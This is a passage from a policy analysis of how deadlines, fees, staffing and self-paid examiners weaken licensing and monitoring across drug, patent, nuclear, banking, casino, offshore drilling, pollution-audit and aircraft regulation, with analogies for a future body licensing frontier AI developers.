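The FDA may have run out of time to consult outsiders and write careful labels, since both happen late in a review. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of having to rush labels at the end. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee of outside experts. They were less certain that drugs approved just before a deadline were especially unlikely to go before one, because only one of their two statistical models gave a significant result. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription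 for Error?*, 2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups also start pressing the agency as a deadline approaches.

Another explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so reviewers have already decided on the easy ones when the deadline arrives. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by matching drugs approved near the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times, but they could match only on characteristics they had measured. They acknowledged that an unmeasured difference might still explain the result.

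Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reported that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After they corrected both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's 2008 letter, so they were defending their agency's record, but that does not make their corrections wrong. With so few withdrawals, a handful of corrected entries could decide whether the result is significant. The evidence is strong that deadlines bunched approvals, but suggestive at best that those approvals were less safe.

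Even if the safety result is right, many of these cases may not be false approvals. A drug that gets a black-box warning usually stays on sale because it still helps some patients, so the mistake may have been in the label. The 2012 study also can't show whether deadlines made the FDA approve a larger share of the drugs it reviewed, because it covered only approved drugs. A reviewer who runs out of time can instead refuse an application and send the work back to the company.

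### Less time, more patents

Patents provide better evidence on that point because researchers can see the refusals. Although a patent is not a safety licence, a patent examiner also has to decide in limited time whether an application meets a legal standard. Examiners in the United States spend an average of about 19 hours on each application. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied what happens when examiners have less time.

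The US Patent Office expects examiners to work faster each time they move up a pay grade, and each promotion cuts the allotted time by roughly 10 to 15%. Within a technical field, supervisors generally assign applications at random, so promotion should not bring an examiner better inventions. Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner with herself at earlier grades.

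| Pay grade | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Hours per application, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | Same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
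| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners granted 68% of all applications in the data, so even the smaller total of 10.3 points is a large change. They also searched less for earlier inventions and were less likely to reject an application as obvious. Such rejections take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents and explain why combining them would have been obvious.

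Reduced supervision might explain some of the rise in grant rates at the top two promotions in the table, where examiners gain the right to sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval. But grant rates also rose at the lower promotions, where supervision stayed the same. Frakes and Wasserman found no change in bonuses or work credits that would explain the rise.

More grants could be an improvement if examiners with plenty of time were refusing good inventions. To test this, the researchers looked at inventions whose owners had also applied for patents in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar rules but spend more on each application. When American examiners had less time, the inventions they approved were less likely to receive patents at the other two offices. This suggests that at least some of the extra patents were weak, although the test covers only inventions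 valuable enough for someone to seek protection abroad.

Lack of time pushes American patent examiners towards approval because the law presumes that an invention deserves a patent. An examiner who can't find and write down a reason to refuse has to grant it. If applicants had to prove their case instead, the same shortage of time might lead to more refusals. Similarly, under OpenAI's proposal for testing frontier models, a company could release its model if the government missed the deadline. If developers had to earn a licence with evidence, an overworked official could refuse or ask for more evidence, but she would have to resist pressure from whoever was waiting for the model.

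Money can also influence patent decisions. The Patent Office collects further fees when it issues and renews a patent. In testimony to the US Senate, Wasserman cited research showing that the office grants more patents when it is short of money. She proposed charging the full cost of examination in advance and abolishing the fee for issuing a patent. A body that licensed AI developers could likewise charge for the review at the start and nothing extra for approval.

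### A crypto licence in Malta

Malta's financial regulator had enough staff but still approved a crypto firm before resolving important problems. Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, a firm authorised in one member state can serve customers in all of them. A small country can therefore gain jobs and fees from a licence while most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

In July 2025, the EU's European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published a review of how Malta had authorised and supervised one such firm. According to BusinessNow.mt, the reviewers found that Malta fully met expectations on resources and largely met them on supervision, but only partially met them on authorisation. Several "material issues" were still unresolved when the firm got its licence.

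The reviewers did not understand why Malta had not used the application to make the firm fix key deficiencies, according to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*. An applicant that can't open for business until it fixes its systems has a strong reason to do so quickly. Once the firm has a licence, the regulator has to press it to make the repairs, and revoking the licence is a much bigger step than withholding it would have been.

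Malta has promoted itself as a home for crypto firms and introduced its own rules for them in 2018, years before the EU regulation applied. When the review came out, Malta's regulator, the MFSA (2025), said the review supported the country's position as "a leading jurisdiction" in supervising fast-growing sectors, even though it had found fault with the MFSA's licensing. This response is consistent with a growth mandate but does not prove one. Officials might instead have trusted a firm they already knew under the 2018 rules, or expected to settle the remaining issues quickly.

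ESMA addressed its recommendations to every national regulator, not just Malta's, and asked them to look closely at applicants' business models and computer systems, according to Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations*. One review of one firm cannot show whether Malta was more lenient than its neighbours, and the unresolved issues may never have hurt a customer.

### When the standard of proof is too strict

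Weaker approvals would matter less if regulators started out too strict. The best argument that they do comes from medicines. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, point out that patients may go without helpful treatments while the FDA reviews them, and that companies may develop fewer drugs because approval is slow and expensive.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked how much proof the FDA should demand. Under the usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. The researchers instead chose the standard that would do patients the least expected harm, weighing the side effects of a useless drug against the harm of going without a useful one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, that standard let through roughly a quarter of useless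 drugs. For some less deadly diseases, it was close to the usual standard or stricter.

A simplified example shows why the difference can be so large. Imagine 100 useless drugs and 100 useful ones, in trials big enough to detect a useful drug 80% of the time. Under the 2.5% standard, the regulator approves two or three useless drugs and rejects 20 useful ones. If the standard rises to 25%, with trials of the same size, about 25 useless drugs pass but only two useful ones fail. The regulator accepts about 22 more false approvals to avoid 18 false refusals. That is probably a good trade-off for a dying patient with no other treatment, but probably not for someone with mild hay fever.

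The calculation should include the harm from drugs that don't work, which cost money and may draw patients away from trials of better treatments. Some people who wanted faster approval later regretted it. One AIDS activist, quoted by Carpenter and colleagues, lamented that campaigners and regulators had together put toxic drugs on the market without rigorous evidence that they worked.

Isakov and her colleagues also do not support rushing reviews. An agency could accept weaker evidence for pancreatic cancer drugs and still spend just as long checking that the trial data are genuine. If it announces the new standard and explains why, patients and doctors know what an approval means. But a reviewer who skips an advisory committee to meet a month-end deadline changes the standard without telling anyone.

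Some delay has little to do with the standard of proof. In *An FDA Report Card*, Tabarrok compared 12 FDA review divisions, using nearly 200 products launched between 2004 and 2012, and found wide variation in performance. If the slower divisions had harder drugs to review, the gap may be justified. If not, they could adopt the faster divisions' methods and save time without approving any drug they would now refuse.

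### Nuclear reactors in eighteen months

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long had a reputation for being slow and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its first design application. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017, finished its safety review in August 2020 and completed certification only in early 2023. Few start-ups could survive such a long and expensive process, and some probably never applied because of it.

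But licensing explains only part of why the United States has built so few reactors. Licensing two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took four years, from the application in 2008 to approval in 2012. Building them took another twelve, and the second entered service in 2024. Over the same period, the NRC licensed several other reactors that utilities then decided not to build, and faster licensing would not have made those projects affordable.

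Congress tried to speed up nuclear licensing with the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The law gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a mild growth mandate by telling it to rewrite its mission statement to include efficiency and avoiding unnecessary limits on nuclear energy. It also set licensing deadlines for some reactors at existing sites and cut the hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors. To help the agency work faster, the law made it easier to hire specialists.

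President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, went much further. It told the NRC to set deadlines of 18 months for a final decision on any new reactor and one year for a final decision on keeping an existing one running. The NRC could extend a deadline only if the applicant was at fault. To enforce the deadlines, the order called for a cap on the hourly fees the NRC could collect from an applicant, so a longer review would cost the agency money. A reactor would not be approved automatically if the NRC missed the deadline, but the agency would face financial pressure similar to what the FDA has faced since 1992.

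The FDA and the NRC differ in an important way on staffing. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, partly because of the new fees. Trump's order called for staff cuts at the NRC, although it allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow. Almost 200 people left the NRC in roughly the first eight months of 2025, according to the Financial Times. Trump also dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, that June.

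Approvals have become faster. The NRC had planned to spend about 27 months on the safety review of a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower wants to build in Wyoming. It finished in 18 months, in December 2025, and the commissioners authorised construction the following March. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, called the review rushed. He objected that the reactor has no conventional containment building and that the NRC had left important safety questions for later.

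The NRC can legitimately leave some questions open at this stage, because TerraPower still needs a licence to operate the plant. By then, the company will have spent billions of dollars and Wyoming will be waiting for the electricity. A refusal will do far more damage than it would have in 2025, which raises the approval cut-off, the highest risk the NRC would accept. The deadline may therefore weaken the later decision on the operating licence.

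Nobody can yet say whether the faster reviews are worse. TerraPower does not expect to finish its plant until around 2030, and serious reactor accidents are so rare that several years without one would prove little. The order also gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish a wholesale revision of its rules, so the standards may change as well as the pace of reviews.

### More staff, less repetition or fewer checks

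Review time is a poor measure of thoroughness because an application can sit in a queue for a year before anyone opens it. If an agency hires more reviewers and clears the queue, applicants get faster answers and each file still gets the same attention. This may explain much of the drop in average American drug review times, from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter recommended that Congress pay for more FDA staff instead of relying so heavily on deadlines, Harvard Magazine reported.

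Reviewers can also save time by not repeating work. Kairos Power waited about 26 months for a permit to build a test reactor in Tennessee, which it received in December 2023. Permits for two similar reactors next door then took only about 16 months, because the NRC could rely on much of its earlier review. Both approvals came before Trump's deadlines. This method is safe as long as the new reactor resembles the old one in the ways that matter, so reviewers still have to check that it does.

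The patent examiners had no such advantage. After a promotion, they had less time to read each application, although the applications were no simpler. This kind of cut would show up in the hours of review per application, but might not show up in the average waiting time. For reactors, it would also help to know how many safety questions the NRC postponed and whether its staff had wanted to settle them first.

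A body that licensed frontier AI developers could reuse some of its work. If a company had passed a demanding security test in March and changed little since, officials could reasonably rely on that result when the company applied to release another model in June. They could not rely in the same way on the old model's safety tests, because the company would be releasing the new model for abilities the old one lacked. With a fixed deadline and no additional staff, officials would have the least time to repeat the safety tests.

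## Does monitoring weaken once a licence has been granted?

A regulator that approves a company too hastily can still catch the mistake if it keeps checking the company. Outsiders struggle to tell whether it does, because a company with few recorded faults may be well run or may just have a lenient examiner. American banking is an unusual case where researchers can separate these explanations, because state and federal authorities take turns examining the same banks.

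### Two examiners for one bank

US states license many banks, but a federal agency also supervises each one. That agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise usually the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law, the Riegle Act, encouraged state and federal examiners to alternate so that healthy banks would not face both in the same year. Examiners arrive every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. They rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5, both overall and on six components, including capital, loans and management. A poor rating can raise the bank's insurance costs and block a merger.

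Banks can choose a state or a national licence, and a risky bank might choose the one with the more lenient supervisor. A simple comparison of supervisors therefore can't separate the effect of weak banks from the effect of lenient supervision. Under rotation, federal and state examiners take turns on a fixed schedule. If ratings tend to fall when federal examiners arrive and recover when state examiners return, the banks' health can't plausibly explain it, because thousands of banks would have to weaken and recover on the same timetable.

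Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found this pattern in examinations from 1996 to 2010.

| Rating changes | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades, banks shared with the Federal Reserve | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades, banks shared with the FDIC | 60% | 40% |
| Downgrades, all banks | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
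| Upgrades, all banks | 45% | 55% |

In the version published a year later, Agarwal and colleagues (2014) also report that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. The gap was widest for the rating of a bank's management, which probably leaves examiners the most discretion. While federal examiners were in charge, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital. Some banks began adjusting their figures in the six months before a federal visit, so the gap in ratings might have been larger if they had been unable to prepare.

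The state examiners were probably missing real problems, or seeing them and waiting, and the federal examiners were probably not being too harsh. The researchers measured how much tougher federal examiners had been than state examiners on each bank in the past. When that gap was one standard deviation larger, the bank was 40% more likely to later become a "problem bank", with a rating of 4 or 5. This held after they allowed for the bank's earlier ratings and for how often its examiners disagreed in either direction, since frequent disagreement might only mean that the bank was complicated. They also found no sign that banks lent less under federal supervision.

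But a problem bank is one that examiners have rated badly, so this outcome depends partly on the examiners themselves. Bank failures were too rare for the same test. States with higher failure rates did have more lenient examiners, but a weak local economy could have caused both. State officials disputed some of the data and the researchers' independence. Two of the four researchers worked for regional Federal Reserve banks when the state supervisors' association commented on an early draft (CSBS, 2012).

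The study also examined why some states were more lenient than others, and found that unemployment mattered most. When it was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings grew by about 50%, perhaps because state officials did not want to endanger local jobs and lending. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, were stricter. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. The study found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were stricter, possibly because those examiners were better at their work.

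None of this shows that examiners become more lenient with time. Average ratings worsened by about a quarter of a point over eight examinations, although banks needed a 1 or a 2 to join the rotation and so had more room to worsen than to improve. The start of the rotation provides better evidence on reduced monitoring, because banks that had faced federal examiners at every examination began to see them at every other one. Compared with similar national banks, these banks saw their ratings improve, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. The fall in reported bad loans could look like progress, but it came when the stricter federal examiners were visiting half as often.

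### Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners found many faults at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) but did not make the bank fix them in time. SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. Its parent company grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. The bank put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, 2023, and California closed the bank the next day.

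Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. Examiners had criticised its plans for meeting withdrawals in November 2021, and in May 2022 told the bank that its risk management was "not effective". They also noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but until November 2022 they raised these only as advice. They did not downgrade the bank until August 2022. Staff then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed SVB to fixing its weaknesses, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

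One reason was a lack of time. Supervisors' scheduled hours for SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. The bank's assets roughly doubled over the same period, based on figures in the Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), so hours per dollar of assets fell by about 70%. It is hard to see why a bank that doubled in size would need less examination, even if it didn't need twice as much.

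The Fed had also raised the size at which a bank moves to its large-bank supervisors, from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. The change followed a 2018 law that relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks, and it delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years. When SVB finally moved in 2021, its supervisory team grew from about 8 people to 20. The new team inherited satisfactory ratings, and some staff doubted they could reasonably lower them so soon.

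Staff told the Fed's reviewers that they had also felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, though no written policy required this. In 2021, they warned SVB to expect an informal enforcement action over its computer systems, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not support it. The higher size threshold was a public decision that voters and legislators could contest. The demand for more evidence is closer to monitoring drift, because nobody announced it and staff learned it from one another.

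The effect of that pressure is disputed. Michael Barr, who ordered the Fed's review, had succeeded Randal Quarles, under whom the change took place, so he had some interest in blaming the earlier regime. Quarles told Bloomberg News (*Fed Bosses Steered Examiners Away From Probing Problems Like SVB*) that there was never a "policy initiative" to scrutinise supervisory hours. That may be true, since the staff did not claim there was a formal one. Quarles had also left the post in October 2021, before the long delays of 2022.

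The inspector general put more weight on supervisors' failure to adapt to the bank's growth, a poor handover between the two teams, and too little attention to rising interest rates. The law firm Davis Polk (2023) argued that, if this account is right, weakening banks' procedural protections in response would be a mistake. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) similarly blamed examiners for acting like management consultants instead of concentrating on the risks that could make a bank fail. But the inspector general also listed insufficient examiner hours among the causes, so the accounts partly overlap. The fall in hours is the firmest evidence of weaker monitoring because it comes from schedules rather than staff recollections after a disaster.

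Supervision has since moved further in the direction Barr criticised. In 2025, the Fed's new vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, announced plans to cut the Board's supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026. She told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on processes and paperwork. The FDIC and the regulator of national banks proposed to reserve formal warnings mainly for problems that could cause a bank material financial harm.

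Under that approach, examiners might have issued fewer findings about SVB's governance but would have had strong reason to pursue its bond losses, which could be an improvement. But they would also have to show that a weakness was financially serious before warning a bank about it. SVB's examiners were still collecting evidence when the bank collapsed, and with fewer staff they would probably take longer.

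A body that licensed frontier AI developers could easily fall behind in the same way. SVB tripled in size in two years, and an AI developer can replace its main product in a few months. If the licensing body assigned examiners based on the developer's state at its last renewal, a team meant for a small company could end up inspecting a much more powerful one.

### Crown's Melbourne casino

SVB's supervisors moved too slowly to use their heavier penalties. In Melbourne, an inquiry established serious misconduct, but the state still let the company keep its licence.

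Crown Resorts runs Melbourne's only casino, and Victoria's gambling regulator had to review every five years whether the company was fit to run it. In 2016, Chinese police arrested a group of Crown's employees for promoting gambling in China, and the regulator took more than three years to investigate. In 2018, before finishing that investigation, it concluded that Crown was still suitable. In 2019, journalists reported that criminals were laundering money through Crown's casinos. In February 2021, an inquiry in New South Wales found the company unfit to run its new casino in Sydney. Victoria appointed a former judge, Ray Finkelstein, to lead the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence (2021) only after that finding.

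Finkelstein's inquiry took eight months. According to GGRAsia (2021), a casino news service, he found Crown unsuitable and its conduct "illegal, dishonest, unethical and exploitative". He also found that Crown had misled the regulator and obstructed its investigations. The regulator had depended heavily on Crown for information about Crown, as California's officials had depended on Cruise. It lacked a royal commission's powers to compel evidence, so some of the difference in speed is excusable. But in 2018 it did not treat the company's evasiveness as a reason to doubt its fitness, although it could have.

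Finkelstein recommended that Crown spend two years under a special manager appointed by the government instead of losing its licence at once. He thought that Crown would probably reform under close supervision and that Victoria would benefit if it did, according to Business News Australia's *Royal Commission deems Crown Melbourne too big to fail* (2021). The casino also employed thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. At the end of the two years, Crown would have to show why it should keep the licence. Without that requirement, the regulator would have had to build a case for cancellation against a company that had obstructed its earlier investigations.

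Western Australia reached almost the same result. A royal commission found Crown unsuitable to run the state's only casino, in Perth, but recommended corrective measures and an independent monitor, according to The Drop's *Crown Unsuitable to Hold Perth Casino Gaming Licence*. The responsible minister accepted that state regulators, as well as Crown, had failed.

These decisions fit the prediction that a government will hesitate to revoke a licence when many people depend on the holder. They are weaker evidence that the hesitation did harm. Crown changed its senior management, the investment firm Blackstone bought it in 2022, and the Victorian regulator fined it heavily. In 2024, the regulator that had replaced the old one after the scandal judged Crown fit to keep the Melbourne licence. If that judgment is sound, the state reformed the company without closing the casino. Still, other licence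 holders could reasonably conclude that they would stay in business even after a finding as bad as the one against Crown, and that their owners and managers would suffer most of the consequences.

If a government depends on an AI developer so heavily that it can't revoke its licence, it could also appoint a special manager. The manager would work inside the developer with access to every meeting and document, and the government could require the developer to earn its licence back. It would be difficult to find someone with enough technical knowledge who did not already work for a competitor.

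### The Minerals Management Service

The US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to manage oil, gas and other minerals under federal waters. The agency sold companies the right to drill, inspected their rigs and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history.

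According to the Associated Press (2026), the department's inspector general reported in 2008 that agency employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and had sex and used drugs with employees of energy companies. That scandal mostly concerned staff who handled revenue, so it is weak evidence about rig inspections. A May 2010 report by the inspector general is more relevant to safety. It found that an inspector in Louisiana had examined one company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there, and had recorded no violations.

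Critics thought revenue gave the agency a reason to keep companies drilling. A safety inspector who shuts down a rig delays income that her own agency is supposed to collect. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial. Gifts and job offers can corrupt inspectors even at an agency that collects no money. To isolate the effect of revenue, researchers would need to know whether inspectors were more lenient towards rigs that paid more, after allowing for how safe the rigs were.

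After the spill, the department divided the agency's work among three offices. One sold leases and reviewed environmental effects, another enforced safety, and a third collected revenue. The split removed two conflicts of interest, because inspectors no longer shared an agency with royalty collectors or answered to a director who was also responsible for leasing more of the seabed.

On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged leasing and safety into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, still keeps revenue collection, but only that, in a separate office to avoid future conflicts of interest. One director will now oversee both the leases and the inspectors, and must enforce safety while advancing the Trump administration's priorities on "energy dominance" and critical minerals.

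The department argues that duplicate management and computer systems wasted money and made coordination harder. It also points out that the safety rules adopted after 2010 remain in force and that inspectors carry out more than 12,000 inspections a year. Its order attributes the disaster mainly to the companies' failures rather than to how MMS was organised. This is a weak argument for the merger, because companies can be mainly to blame for an accident that a more independent inspector would have prevented.

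Reviews after the spill had called for separating leasing from safety, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*. Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official who worked on the spill response, told the outlet that when one agency does both, the push to issue licences "starts to overwhelm". Two days before Burgum signed the order, Democrats in Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate the reorganisation, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), published by Rep. Jared Huffman's office.

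The merger is too recent for anyone to measure its effects. Burgum gave the director nine months to settle the new structure, including who has authority over safety enforcement, and a year to report on how the inspection programme has expanded. The number of inspections could easily rise even if inspectors lost the power to overrule a leasing manager and stop work. Figures on how often inspectors order a shutdown and how often someone senior reverses them would be more informative.

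### Judging regulators by their disasters

All three cases are famous because something went badly wrong, which makes them poor evidence of how often monitoring weakens. Suppose there are 1,000 licensed firms and regulators have cut inspections at 300 of them. If 1% of the firms in each group fail, ten firms will fail, including three where inspections were cut. Investigators could write a convincing account of neglect for each of those three, even though the cuts made no difference. To learn whether inspections matter, they also need to know how many of the 990 surviving firms had their inspections cut.

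The change in the Fed's attitude presumably affected many other banks of SVB's size, and most of them survived, so weaker supervision can't explain why SVB failed when the others didn't. Its uninsured deposits and long-term bonds explain that much better. Supervision may explain why nobody made the bank change course, but the Fed itself warned that it is hard to tell from one failure how much to blame managers, rules, supervisors and the economy.

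Investigators also know the outcome, so they can pick out the warning that mattered from hundreds of pages. The examiner at the time had to weigh it against many warnings that came to nothing. If SVB's peers had about ten open findings each, then findings alone were not a sign of imminent collapse, but SVB's 31 should have attracted attention.

Regulators that keep monitoring closely rarely face an inquiry, because inquiries usually follow disasters. If examiners had forced SVB to sell some of its long-term bonds in 2021, the bank might still be open, and its managers might still object to the lost profits. Without a bank run, no commission would have investigated. For the same reason, studying disasters doesn't show how often strict supervisors impose costs on sound companies needlessly.

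The study of rotating examiners largely avoids these problems because it includes thousands of banks that never failed. But it covers mostly small banks in one country, and its researchers did not observe what the examiners were thinking. Someone with the Fed's records could combine the advantages of both kinds of evidence. They could find every bank whose scheduled examination hours fell sharply between 2017 and 2020, match each with a similar bank whose hours held steady, and compare how the two groups coped when interest rates rose.

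## What happens when the licensed firm pays or supplies its own examiner?

The examiners who rated American banks worked for the government. In many other industries, a firm hires and pays its own examiner, who has a reason to be lenient if they want more business. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much difference this makes. Researchers chose at random which firms would lose control of their examiners, so the evidence does not come from studying disasters.

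### Factories and their auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in its wastewater and smoke. The auditor's report goes to the state's pollution control board, which can fine a factory, close it, or have its water and electricity cut off.

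The system had safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification. But regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. Collecting and analysing the samples properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. The board barely used the reports because it did not trust them.

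Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants kept hiring their own auditors. At the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which was enough to cover the work.
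- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had reported most readings as just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

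| Measure | Plants that hired their auditor | Plants with the four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The changes therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where it was randomly assigned. This suggests that the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

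Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new system than at the others. Most of the improvement was in waste water, with no clear change in smoke. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and limiting the influence of the highest 1% of readings reduces it to about 0.11 standard deviations.

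The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. An accurate report put these plants at the greatest risk of severe penalties. The board threatened closure or ordered the power cut off over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half.

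The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the plants got them all together, but Duflo and colleagues did find some clues. Auditors' pollution readings at these plants jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, though other things could have changed between the two years. They also found tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at the ordinary plants after a back-check there.

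In theory, each change could easily fail on its own. Auditors could take higher pay and keep inventing numbers if nobody checked their work. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win business, despite the back-checks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the samples. A government that copied only one of the four changes should not expect an 80% reduction.

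The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. The researchers estimate the social benefits at about $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but these figures rely on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

### Drivers who shop for a pass

Most US states that test car emissions leave the tests to private garages. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, so drivers prefer lenient garages, which are easier to find where there are more garages to choose from.

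In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The study was observational, and the higher pass rates could arise because garages might cluster where people drive cleaner cars. But cleaner cars would not explain why customers were more likely to leave after a failure when they had other garages nearby.

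In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found another sign of leniency. When a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. They took this as evidence that inspectors were manipulating the tests.

Competition among garages helped their customers, the drivers, but not the people who breathe the exhaust. A garage with no rivals could fail a car without losing the driver's business. Bennett and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a monopoly may therefore be less corrupt than two competing firms, although it may also be slower and more expensive. Anyone who wants competing private verifiers to examine AI developers has to deal with the same incentive to pass customers to keep their business.

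### Boeing staff who act for the government

In aircraft regulation, the examiner can be one of the manufacturer's own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design, the factory's ability to build it, and each finished plane. It delegates much of the checking to a unit inside Boeing whose members legally represent the FAA, although Boeing employs and pays them. These employees run tests, approve design changes and issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished plane matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA decides which tasks to delegate and audits the unit.

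In March 2017, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of a design from the 1960s. Boeing had fitted larger engines, which could push the nose up in some conditions, so it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, a faulty reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. The two crashes killed 346 people.

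In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its managers' lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the committee also cited production pressure and a "culture of concealment".

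The committee found several cases in which Boeing employees who represented the FAA did not tell it about important problems. In one case, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test but did not report it to the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had sometimes perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

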